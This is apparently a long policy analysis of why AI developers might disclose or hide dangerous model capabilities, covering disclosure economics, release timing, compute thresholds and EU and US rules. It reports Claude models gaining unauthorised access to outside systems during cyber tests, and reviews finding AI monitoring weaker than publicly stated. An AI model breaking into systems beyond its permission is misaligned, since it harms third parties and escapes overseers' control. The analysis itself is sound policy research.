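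Disclosure can also be expensive, most obviously because the information helps competitors. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that even a fixed cost is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose companies are worth anything from zero to $100m, with all values equally likely, and proving a company's value to investors costs $10m. Companies worth less than $20m then stay silent. Investors know this and price a silent company at the average for that group, $10m. A company worth $20m would also be left with $10m after paying for the proof, so it gains nothing by disclosing. For an AI developer, the added risk of a restriction discourages disclosure in the same way, except that this risk is larger for more dangerous models.

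*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) describes the second well-known obstacle to unravelling. It examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not harm the company's future earnings. One of Dye's explanations is that investors cannot tell whether a manager has any information. If proof costs nothing for the same range of companies, but half of all managers know nothing about their company's value, then managers who know that their company is worth less than about $41m keep quiet. Investors cannot assume the worst about these companies, because many of the silent managers do know nothing.

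Of these explanations, Dye's probably fits AI best. Buyers know that the apple seller has counted his apples, but officials often don't know whether a developer has run a particular test, how hard it tried, or even whether the model exists. From outside, a developer hiding worrying results looks like one that hasn't tested yet, so every developer that really hasn't tested its model makes it easier for others to hide their results. A rule that required all developers to run the same tests by a fixed date would make hiding much harder, even if officials never ran a test themselves, because a missing result would then suggest that the developer was hiding it.

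### Two audiences

A public announcement reaches investors, customers, regulators and rivals at once. Investors reward a developer for having a very capable model, but regulators may restrict the model because it is so capable.

*Voluntary Disclosure with a Strategic Opponent* (Wagenhofer, 1990) analysed a company that wants a high share price but faces an opponent who may do something costly to it after hearing its news. In an invented example, the opponent is a regulator, and companies' models score between 0 and 100 on a capability test, with all scores equally likely. Each point is worth $1m to investors. The regulator restricts a company if it knows or expects the score to be 60 or more, and a restriction costs the company $45m.

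In one possible equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that nobody can improve on alone, companies with scores below about 41 stay silent because their scores would disappoint investors, and companies between 60 and about 86 stay silent because their scores would trigger the restriction. The average score across both groups is about 41, so investors value a silent company at $41m, and the regulator, expecting a score of 41, does not restrict it. A company with a score of 70 would be left with $25m after the restriction if it announced its score, so it does better by staying silent. A company with a score of 95 would be left with $50m, so it announces and accepts the restriction.

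In this equilibrium, the regulator hears about some harmless models and the most powerful ones, but misses most of the models that are just dangerous enough to restrict. If the industry works at all like this, a few spectacular announcements are poor evidence that developers in general are frank. In a second equilibrium, investors take silence to mean that a model is worthless, so every company discloses its score. The outcome depends on what investors and officials think silence means, which a regulator can influence, for example by publishing a list of the results it expects from each developer.

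A regulator that wants information cannot rely on investors to support disclosure. In *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988) studied a company whose financing is visible to both investors and a competitor, whose reaction affects the company's profits. In the equilibria they consider reasonable, the company's expected profit is as high as possible, averaged over everything the company might know. Investors may pay too much for some companies and too little for others, but these errors cancel out, so the average depends on the competitor's reaction. By the same reasoning, if restrictions cost AI companies a lot on average, their investors may be content for them to disclose little to anyone.

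In Ding's model of AI safety warnings, the second audience is a rival that may speed up. A warning proves only that the danger is real, but the rival knows that dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so it may decide that it is falling behind. The rival cannot speed up after every warning. If it did, so many advanced developers would stay silent to protect their lead that the remaining warnings would come mostly from companies not worth chasing.

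This example applies Ding's equations to invented figures. Suppose 60% of the developers that find a danger are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if a warning is at least 50% likely to come from an advanced developer. A warning brings its sender $350m in benefits and costs anything up to $1,000m to prepare. If the rival speeds up, an advanced developer loses $300m and a less advanced one loses $100m. Advanced developers then warn 20% of the time and the others 30%, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings.

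If a subsidy raises the benefit to $420m, the rates of warning rise to 24% and 36%. But the rival now speeds up after 60% of warnings, so total racing rises by 44%. The mix of developers behind the warnings stays the same, and an official who looked only at the published warnings would see a fifth more of them and no sign of the extra racing. Ding also finds that adding a confidential reporting channel to public warnings sharply reduces the chance that each public warning makes the rival speed up.

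There is little evidence yet on how strongly AI companies react to each other's warnings. OpenAI expanded its trusted-access programme for cyber tools shortly after Anthropic's April announcement, but Ding accepts that nobody can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. The announcement also included test results, so rivals had more than the warning to judge Anthropic's progress by. Ding's clearer example is from mathematics. OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That shows a company reacting to news of progress, though not to a safety warning.

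### The ratchet effect

So far the developer has had one model and one decision to make. In practice it will release another model within months, and the government will remember what it learned from the last one.

The standard example comes from planned economies. A planner sets a factory an output target and pays a bonus for beating it, then uses this year's output to set next year's target. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) shows how this weakens the bonus. Suppose the planner adds a share λ of any overshoot to the next target, and the manager discounts future money at a rate of r a year. An extra unit of output then earns only r/(r + λ) of the advertised bonus, because it raises later targets and so reduces later bonuses. With a discount rate of 10% and a share of 30%, the manager effectively gets a quarter of the advertised bonus, and has good reason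 to hold back output.

Weitzman's planner follows a fixed rule, but in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985), the planner chooses new terms each period based on what it has learned. A productive factory may then imitate an unproductive one at first to get easier terms later. The planner might do better by promising not to use what it learns, but the factory has no reason to believe the promise because the planner will want to break it once it has the information.

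A developer that describes its model fully is in a similar position to the productive factory. Anthropic's frank description of Mythos, for instance, helped make that model the standard for the company's next release. In the first example, if an announcement also raised the chance of an order against the developer's next model by 10 percentage points, with the same loss at stake, the expected cost would rise by $100m, and the commercial gain would have to exceed $350m rather than $250m for announcing to pay. The effect is smaller for a company that discounts the future heavily, perhaps because it is short of money or expects to lose its lead.

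A criterion with a fixed, published threshold protects developers from the ratchet better than named orders do, because officials cannot quietly tighten it after reading one company's report. But AI capabilities change quickly, and a threshold that nobody can adjust will soon cover either nearly every new model or the wrong ones. If officials can adjust the threshold, developers will keep worrying about how their reports will be used. Discounts for candour raise the same doubt. A developer will value a 30% lighter restriction in full only if it believes officials will still honour it after they have seen the test results.

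### Rivals

The loss from restriction, L, depends partly on whether rivals are restricted too. Under a named order, only one company has to withdraw its model, and its customers can move to competitors whose models may be just as capable. Suppose these departures account for half of the $1,000m loss in the example. If a general criterion restricts the competitors too, those customers have no better model to move to, and the loss is only $500m. With a 50% chance of discovery, the fine needed to make candour pay then drops from $600m to $100m. This advantage of general criteria outweighs, on some figures, the drawback that they make restriction more certain.

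But if competitors stay silent and officials don't find their models, a developer that reports honestly still loses customers to them. Kolt and colleagues list this among the obstacles to reporting, since developers may be reluctant to expose themselves without some assurance that competitors will do the same. Each company that stays silent then increases the number of customers the next one could lose by reporting.

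Rivals can also report a developer's capabilities to the government, as Amazon did with its finding about Fable 5, although Amazon was also an investor in Anthropic. Suppose an order against one developer would bring a rival $400m in new business, and a report to officials raises the chance of such an order by 10 percentage points. The report is worth $40m to the rival on average and requires only some testing and a phone call. If orders apply only to named models, the rival can report safely even if its own model has the same capability. Under a general capability criterion, the report could prompt officials to check the rival's own scores.

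Reports by rivals can discourage or encourage silence, depending on whether they mostly hurt silent companies or open ones. Reports that reveal hidden capabilities raise rQ and make silence less attractive. But reports can also raise rA, because rivals can use a detailed system card to decide where to look and can quote the alarming parts of an announcement. Rivals also have reason to exaggerate. A regulator with its own testers can use such reports as leads and check them, so they mainly threaten companies with something to hide. A regulator without testers has to rely on claims it can't check, and it will more readily believe accusations against a company that has already admitted to a dangerous capability.

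### What the calculation leaves out

Real developers care about more than B and L. Some of what is missing makes silence less attractive than the figures suggest.

Any of the many people working on a frontier model may tell a journalist or an official about a capability that the company is hiding, which raises both rQ and d. Both rise more when it is safer for staff to speak. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found that employees and contracted evaluators of AI companies then had no whistleblower protection, that many had signed non-disclosure agreements, and that the US government had no clear office to receive such reports. It also noted that there was no established way to settle disagreements between an outside evaluator and a company about how serious a finding was. In the table, better protection for staff moves a government to a lower row without any new testing.

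Reputation and legal liability can push a company towards either hiding a danger or disclosing it. Kolt and colleagues point out that reporting incidents and risks may damage a company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits, so companies would have some reason to hide them even if the government never restricted anything. But a company that hides a danger may face much worse publicity and larger claims if someone is hurt and the test results come out. A developer that expects to be in business for decades will give the risk of later exposure more weight than one that needs to raise money by the end of the year.

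People at AI companies may also sincerely want to prevent harm, which the calculation can include as an extra benefit of announcing. Under the named orders of the first example, a developer would announce if it valued protecting other people's systems at more than $50m. Under the self-reporting criterion, with a 50% chance of discovery and no fine or discount, it would have to value that protection at more than $300m. Ding shows that warnings given purely to prevent harm reduce the expected risk of an accident, even when they cause a rival to speed up, because a developer that shares in the danger would not otherwise find them worthwhile. An outside reward for reporting removes that guarantee, since some developers will then issue warnings that cause more harm by provoking racing than they prevent.

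## Understating a model and timing its release

In the calculations above, a developer either announces a capability or keeps quiet about it. Real developers also decide which tests to run, which results to publish and when outsiders can use the model. Dario Amodei acknowledged part of this in a September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but, he wrote, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a very long document can still be incomplete.

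### What a developer can leave out

The simplest way to understate a model is to describe it vaguely. A developer might write that its new model is "better at security tasks" when its staff know the model can break into networks unaided. Readers can see at once that this description is vague, but they need access to the model to find out what it covers. After a public release, they may find out quickly. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days, and rivals have good reason to test an important new model. If only selected partners have the model, far fewer people can test it, and their contracts may stop them from publishing what they find.

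A developer can also run many tests and publish only those on which the model looks ordinary. Suppose it runs 212 tests, 30 of them show an alarming jump, and its system card includes ten results, none of them from those 30. A developer that picked ten results at random would also miss all 30 about one time in five, so readers can't infer much from what is missing. Once the model is public, outside testers can run the missing tests themselves, probably within weeks.

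METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. According to METR (2026), Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire, let METR interview a member of staff and gave it ten business days of access to the model. A developer that hands over this much has little room to pick favourable scores. But METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on Anthropic's information, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed it off. Complete scores can also mislead. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that outsiders struggle to tell whether a model is well behaved or learned in training to do well on tests of good behaviour.

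Weak elicitation is harder to detect than selective publication. METR's June evaluation of Mythos 5 shows the difficulty, even with a cooperative developer. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to its abilities, but the tasks were not enough to find one. The results were consistent with a normal improvement over earlier models, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported that reading. If a developer had put too little effort into its own tests, an outside tester in METR's position would probably notice a very large gap between their scores but could easily miss a moderate one.

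Users might discover an ability missing from the reported results months later, when someone builds better tools around the model. Rivals may suspect it sooner, since they have trained similar models and know how much ability extra effort usually reveals. The developer's own staff know immediately if they had too little time or money for a test. A regulator could avoid part of the problem by asking the developer how many hours, how much computing power and which tools it used to get each score. The regulator can check those details much more easily than it can check whether the score is the highest possible.

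A developer may also test a model properly and then leave what it found out of its public report. Users may never discover the omission if it concerns something they can't see in the product, such as a failure of internal monitoring. Staff who know of the finding can report it if the law protects them. Outside reviewers can discover it if the developer shows them an unpublished version of the report. METR read such a version in March 2026 for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

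A later review shows that such omissions can matter. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

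The withheld examples did not change the overall verdict, but they weakened one of the reasons for it. This matters because a verdict based on limited capabilities stops holding as models improve, while one based on good monitoring might last longer. Readers of the public report did not learn of the problem for about two months. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, and did neither. It may have had a good reason to leave the examples out, since details of a monitoring failure can help people or models evade it.

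### Models that stay inside the company

The hardest model for outsiders to detect is one that the developer uses internally without mentioning it. Staff know about it and rivals may hear rumours, but outside testers and users may learn of it only when it is released or through a leak, as they did with Mythos Preview.

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that developers should answer about such models. The questions cover how the models score on public tests of AI research skills, how much of the company's internal computing goes to them and how long they work without human steering. Four questions get priority because the answers would help outsiders a lot and cost the developer little:

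- What worrying behaviour does the developer watch for, and how would it respond?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?

Charnock and colleagues want developers to report after every significant change in how they use internal models, and at least every 90 days. If developers reported only when they released something, the public might never hear about models used only internally. Even a 90-day schedule allows long delays, though. Anthropic's August report described its models as of July 15, so the information was about a month old when the report appeared. With the same lag, outsiders could wait four months to hear about a model that staff began using just after a cut-off date.

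That report revealed two unreleased successors to Mythos 5. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) says staff used the stronger one, Model 2, heavily for writing software and automating engineering work. Outsiders still had to guess why Anthropic hadn't released it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) considers whether it might be specialised, dangerous or too useful to rivals. Officials would need to know if the model were dangerous, but specialisation would be no cause for concern.

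Voluntary policies can also exclude internal models. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had written a second, weaker safety framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

### False statements and tests that nobody ran

Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks, and regulators can use this record if a company's claims turn out to be wrong.

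A written record works well against false statements. If a developer reports that its model failed a test it passed, a single log file can prove the report false. But a developer that never ran the test has written nothing false and left no log file. Charnock and colleagues mention METR's concern that pressure to publish could discourage companies from looking closely at their own practices.

A developer that chooses not to test for a capability is still understating its model if it could easily have found out. An inspector would need to know how much the test would have cost and how strong the grounds for suspicion were. A developer has a poor excuse for skipping a cheap, standard cyber test after its previous model came close to a threshold, but a good one for failing to think of an unusual test that nobody else had tried.

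Honest developers also miss evidence about their models. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some that it should have covered. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the missed transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

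A developer that deliberately searched too narrowly could have made the same announcement in July. Anthropic's account is more believable because the company published the size and method of both searches and corrected itself within weeks. The fourth incident came to light because an outside organisation was about to receive the files. Requiring developers to describe their searches and give the raw material to someone else would make it riskier to search too narrowly on purpose, without punishing honest mistakes.

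A developer can also test a model thoroughly, say nothing false and still decide a borderline case in its own favour. Anthropic sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and its August report changed the ones for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, almost four months after the date it covered. If a regulation had depended on that threshold, Anthropic could have used the models during those months based on its own interpretation.

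### What a 30-day review costs

The 30-day period of early government access in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. Suppose a stricter, mandatory rule kept every new model off the market for 30 days while officials tested it. Suppose also that a developer has a model that would bring in $10m a day more than its current one, ignoring running costs, and that competitors will overtake the model 120 days after it is ready, whenever the developer releases it. The review would take up 30 of those days and cost the developer $300m, a quarter of the extra revenue it could have earned.

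The cost is much lower if the review delays competitors for just as long. They then overtake the model 30 days later than they otherwise would, so the developer still gets its 120 days of extra revenue, but a month late. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that delay costs about $10m. Nearly all the cost of a review therefore comes from falling behind competitors, so developers have much more reason to avoid a review that applies only to them.

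Exempting models already on the market when a rule starts changes a developer's best release date. Suppose the developer still has safety work to finish. Each day of work it skips brings in $10m from earlier release but adds $15m to the expected cost of accidents and later repairs. Skipping the work loses $5m a day, so the developer would normally finish it. But releasing just before the rule starts also avoids the $300m review. The table shows what the developer gains by rushing out an unfinished model then.

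| When the model would be finished | Gain from rushing if the review applies anyway | Gain from rushing if earlier models are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days after the rule starts | −$50m | $250m |
| 30 days after | −$150m | $150m |
| 60 days after | −$300m | none |
| 90 days after | −$450m | −$150m |

With the exemption, this developer gains by rushing any model due less than 60 days after the rule starts. A rule intended to add a month of scrutiny would cause the developer to skip up to two months of its own safety work. Outsiders would see a cluster of releases just before the rule starts, much as regulators see some banks shrink their balance sheets for the year-end count. Outsiders couldn't easily tell which models were unfinished.

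Lawmakers can avoid a rush of early releases by exempting only models that were on the market before the rule was announced, since developers will then learn of the rule too late to release a model that qualifies. This works less well if the rule is negotiated in public for months first, because developers will guess the cut-off.

The developer could also avoid reviews by presenting new versions as updates to an exempt model. If it releases six versions a year, each worth another $10m a day, avoiding six reviews would be worth about $1,800m a year. It might therefore keep updating the old model indefinitely, and the rule would cover less and less of what people use.

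### Waiting for a rival

A developer may also delay a release so that a competitor's model draws officials' attention first. Suppose two companies have equally capable models ready. The first model released has a 30% chance of being restricted, but the second has only a 20% chance, because the initial alarm has faded or officials have agreed on terms. If a restriction would cost a developer $1,000m, releasing second saves it $100m on average. If each day of delay costs $10m in lost revenue, the developer would wait up to ten days for its rival to release first.

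If both companies reason this way, both wait, and defenders learn about the capability later than they could have. But waiting helps only if officials lose interest, and they may become more alert instead. OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks after the order against Anthropic. A rule that treated every model above a threshold the same way would remove this reason to wait, because a later release would not change the chance of a restriction.

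Rivals might guess why a competitor is delaying a release, but outside testers and users see only the release date. Direct evidence of the reason would have to come from internal plans or staff, and might take years to emerge, perhaps through a lawsuit.

Developers have a good safety reason to release models in stages. Anthropic's partners, for example, had about two months to use Mythos Preview to repair software before Fable 5 reached the public. But staging also means that fewer people can check the developer's claims about its model, and it could keep the model outside a rule that counts only public releases. A staged release hides little if the early users include independent testers who are allowed to publish what they find, but outsiders may learn nothing until the last stage if all the early users are customers bound by confidentiality agreements.

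Delaying a release is easier for a developer that can use the model in the meantime. The developer loses sales, but the model can still help build the next one. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. Such a model may be worth a lot to a developer even without customers. The June letter put this benefit at risk because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as foreign customers. A developer that worries about a similar order now has a stronger reason to keep an internal model secret, since officials cannot name a model in an order if they don't know it exists.

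### Disclosure since June 2026

Within days of the order, some commentators predicted that developers would react this way. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wrote that arbitrary, unexplained use of export controls would "make companies slow-walk new models", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. They blame uncertainty, which would affect every developer, including those that disclose little. Theunissen, in *The Cobra Effect Comes for AI*, expects companies to build in private and publish nothing that officials could use against them. He notes that Anthropic kept customer data for 30 days to catch jailbreaks, and argues that such monitoring made the company easier to scrutinise than less open competitors.

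Both are forecasts, and neither includes an example of a company that has behaved this way. Anthropic had the most direct reason to disclose less, but for the most part it has not done so. Its August report ran to 186 pages, described unreleased models and raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, relates two embarrassing disclosures from it: the company's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and Anthropic had downgraded a verdict it gave in February. A company trying to avoid officials' attention would have had good reason to leave these out.

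Other evidence points towards less disclosure. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR received extensive private data from Anthropic on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

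It would be a mistake to attribute this to the June order, because the earlier exercise was about AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, while the later one was about research methods, which are much more valuable to competitors. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors' work. This is believable, although a company that feared regulators could give the same reason. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

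Calvin's list of complaints includes a case closer to understatement. Anthropic had already disclosed incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems, but it played down their meaning in a letter to Congress, writing that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled this better. Anthropic may have hoped to avoid restrictions, but companies also played down their accidents long before anyone restricted an AI model.

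None of this evidence links a fall in disclosure to the order. Almost all of it comes from one company that had made openness part of its reputation and publishes enough for outsiders to notice a gap. If a more secretive developer were now publishing less, few people could tell. New laws also complicate comparisons over time, since SB 53 requires some documents that developers might otherwise have dropped. A useful study would compare each developer's system cards from before and after June 2026 on the number of tests reported, the effort described, and the time between a model's first internal use and its first public mention.

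### Delay for safety and delay for advantage

In late November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger capabilities. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported both the delay and Amodei's call for new rules.

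Thierer and Chilson had predicted slower releases five months earlier, for a different reason. A company could also announce a delay because it feared an export order, was short of computing power or wanted a rival to go first, and call the delay a safety measure. Amodei accepts that people can suggest ulterior motives for each of the costly safety decisions he lists. Mowshowitz doesn't believe any of them was a scheme, but thinks considerations other than safety sometimes forced the decision.

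One way to judge a delay is to compare it with the danger the developer cites for it. If the danger is misuse by outsiders, it makes sense to withhold the model from the public while trusted staff keep using it. If the danger is theft or misalignment, heavy internal use during the delay would undermine the explanation, because the model could be stolen or misbehave inside the company too. Anthropic's measures fit its stated reasons fairly well, since a model that hasn't been built yet can't be stolen, and the 14-day wait restricts the company's own researchers. By contrast, Anthropic set aside only 24 hours for alignment tests before the wide internal release of Mythos Preview, according to Charnock and colleagues.

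Cost is another clue. At the invented $10m a day, a six-week pause in pretraining would cost $420m if it delayed the release by the full six weeks. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, points out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. A company that was only waiting for a better moment would have less reason to do that.

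A delay's cost is evidence about a developer's motives, but a costly delay may still achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. They consider the original essay a step in the right direction, but think the world needs years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

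How a delay ends can reveal more about the developer's motive than how it begins. A developer that is delaying for safety can say in advance which test the model or the security system has to pass, and then release or train the model when it passes. If the delay ends just after a rival's launch or a change in the law, and the test has still not been passed or was never described, the developer more likely delayed to gain an advantage. When Amodei announced the training delay, he gave a purpose and a rough date but no measurable standard, so outsiders will find it hard to judge in January whether Anthropic has achieved that purpose.

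Evaluators inside the company could judge the delay better. In an earlier essay, Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and he says that Anthropic has begun working with some. They could see whether the computers were ready in November, what staff had planned before the decision and what they did with the six weeks. If the computers were ready and staff had planned to start in November, a shortage of computing power would be an unlikely explanation. If staff had always planned on January, there would have been no real delay.

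## Rules triggered by compute, test results or company size

When officials restrict models based on what they can do, a developer has a reason to understate its model's abilities. Lawmakers can instead base a rule on the number of arithmetic operations used in training or on company size, so that the developer's claims about those abilities don't affect whether the rule applies. However, the rules in Europe and the United States combine these tests in different ways, and at several points a developer's own account of its model still matters.

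### Compute thresholds

The EU's compute threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. California and New York use 10²⁶, ten times as many.

Compute thresholds are attractive mainly because they can be applied early. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, points out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and others can verify it afterwards. Test results come later and are harder to predict. More compute steadily reduces the errors in a model's predictions, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, could do almost no arithmetic until training passed about 2 × 10²² operations. A compute threshold lets officials start talking to a developer before there are any test results to hide. It also spares universities and small companies, which can't afford enough compute to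 reach it.

A large training run is also hard to hide. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and also lying to the government about it, when officials would have a good chance of finding out. That is probably right for models far above the threshold, but outsiders have little evidence about models close to it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) concludes that training OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Its evidence is an estimate of the model's size that Microsoft published in a paper, possibly by accident. To check models close to the threshold, a regulator would need the right to inspect training records.

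The main weakness of a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. According to research cited in the law journal article, better algorithms for language models have had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁵ in two and a half years. Developers would also keep building bigger models. The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, or tenfold about every year and a half. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, while developers learn to use less compute than the threshold to produce the abilities that worried lawmakers.

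Ball argued in 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that developers already try to use less compute because it costs money, and that a threshold gives them another reason to do so. If a developer trains an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, the regulator misses it, even though the developer hasn't cheated. Raising the threshold to keep up with the frontier doesn't solve this, because smaller companies soon reach the same abilities with much less compute.

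Officials also have to decide which operations count toward a compute threshold. When lawmakers first adopted these thresholds, most people assumed pretraining used about 99% of a model's training compute. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers estimated that later training stages used 10% to 20% and expected that share to grow. Developers also use existing models to write training material for new ones, and they often restart training after a failure. The EU counts the compute used to generate training data. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but its definition does not mention generated data.

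Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, 1 × 10²⁵ for later training and another 1 × 10²⁵ to generate data. The EU's method counts all three, for a total of 1.05 × 10²⁶. Without the data generation, the total is 9.5 × 10²⁵, just below California's threshold. A developer could avoid the rule by moving work from training to data generation, and could truthfully describe the change as an engineering decision.

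Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which a developer uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design and then trains the next model below the threshold. Lawmakers could extend the rule to any model that descends from a covered one. But then someone would have to judge how much of the discovery was due to the covered model rather than to human researchers.

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these limits. Transformer and the law journal article both propose using a threshold to select models for closer examination, and basing any restriction on the results. Transformer argues that without such a filter, officials would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no danger, and that many start-ups could not afford them. Under this two-stage system, a developer can't escape testing by keeping quiet about what its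 model can do, but it still benefits if the model does badly in the tests.

### The EU's systemic-risk procedure

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission also starts with compute and can then consider other evidence. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers reserve computers long in advance, so this duty can arise well before training ends. The Commission presumes that such a model is about as capable as the most advanced models and classifies it as posing *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of serious harm to health, safety, security or society that could spread widely. The company must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

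When it notifies the Commission, the company can contest the classification by arguing that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. The company has to prove this, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands.

The Commission can also designate a model individually if the company has failed to notify the Commission about it, or if the model is below the threshold but has capabilities or effects equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the relevant facts, including the size of the model and its training data, its compute, benchmark results and number of users. The company may ask for a reassessment six months after a designation if it has new and objective reasons. The Commission also publishes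 a list of the models that pose systemic risk.

So the EU also ends up naming models. Unlike with the June letter, companies can read in advance which facts count, and they have a set procedure for disputing the result.

The right to contest encourages a company to argue that its model is weak. Suppose a company has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. In quick tests it scores 55 on a benchmark where the leading models score 80, but it would score 70 with another month of elicitation. Before it files its arguments, the company has no reason to do the extra work. Once it has the exemption, it may want to show customers the higher score, but publishing it would give the Commission grounds to designate the model after all. The company therefore has a reason to keep its tests short at first and not disclose later improvements. The Commission could reduce the problem by refusing to consider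 scores without details of how much effort went into obtaining them.

Companies at the frontier will rarely find this route attractive, because they would have to tell the Commission that their best model is mediocre while telling customers the opposite in advertisements the Commission can see. The route is more tempting for a company that spent heavily on training and ended up somewhat behind, because its claim that its model is harmless is plausible and hard to check. Companies also have less at stake than Anthropic did in June, since the classification brings duties but does not take a model off the market.

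Below the threshold, individual designation also gives companies an incentive to hide capabilities, but a weaker one than a named order does. A company with an unusually efficient model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations does not have to notify the Commission. If it publishes striking benchmark results, it gives the Commission some of the evidence needed to designate the model. Without this power, though, the Commission could do nothing about efficient models, which a compute threshold is most likely to miss.

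### The US cyber threshold

Executive Order 14409 uses a capability criterion with no compute filter. The order gave officials 60 days from June 2 to create classified tests and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA has to consult other officials about the threshold, including the head of CISA, the federal agency that protects civilian networks. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials up to 30 days of early access and work with them to choose the trusted partners that get the model next.

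Those 30 days come before the first release to outside partners rather than the public launch, so the order covers part of a staged release that a rule about public launches would miss. If the order had existed in early 2026, officials could have had Mythos Preview for a month before Anthropic gave it to Amazon, Google and the others in April.

The tests cover only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the criterion as the order describes it.

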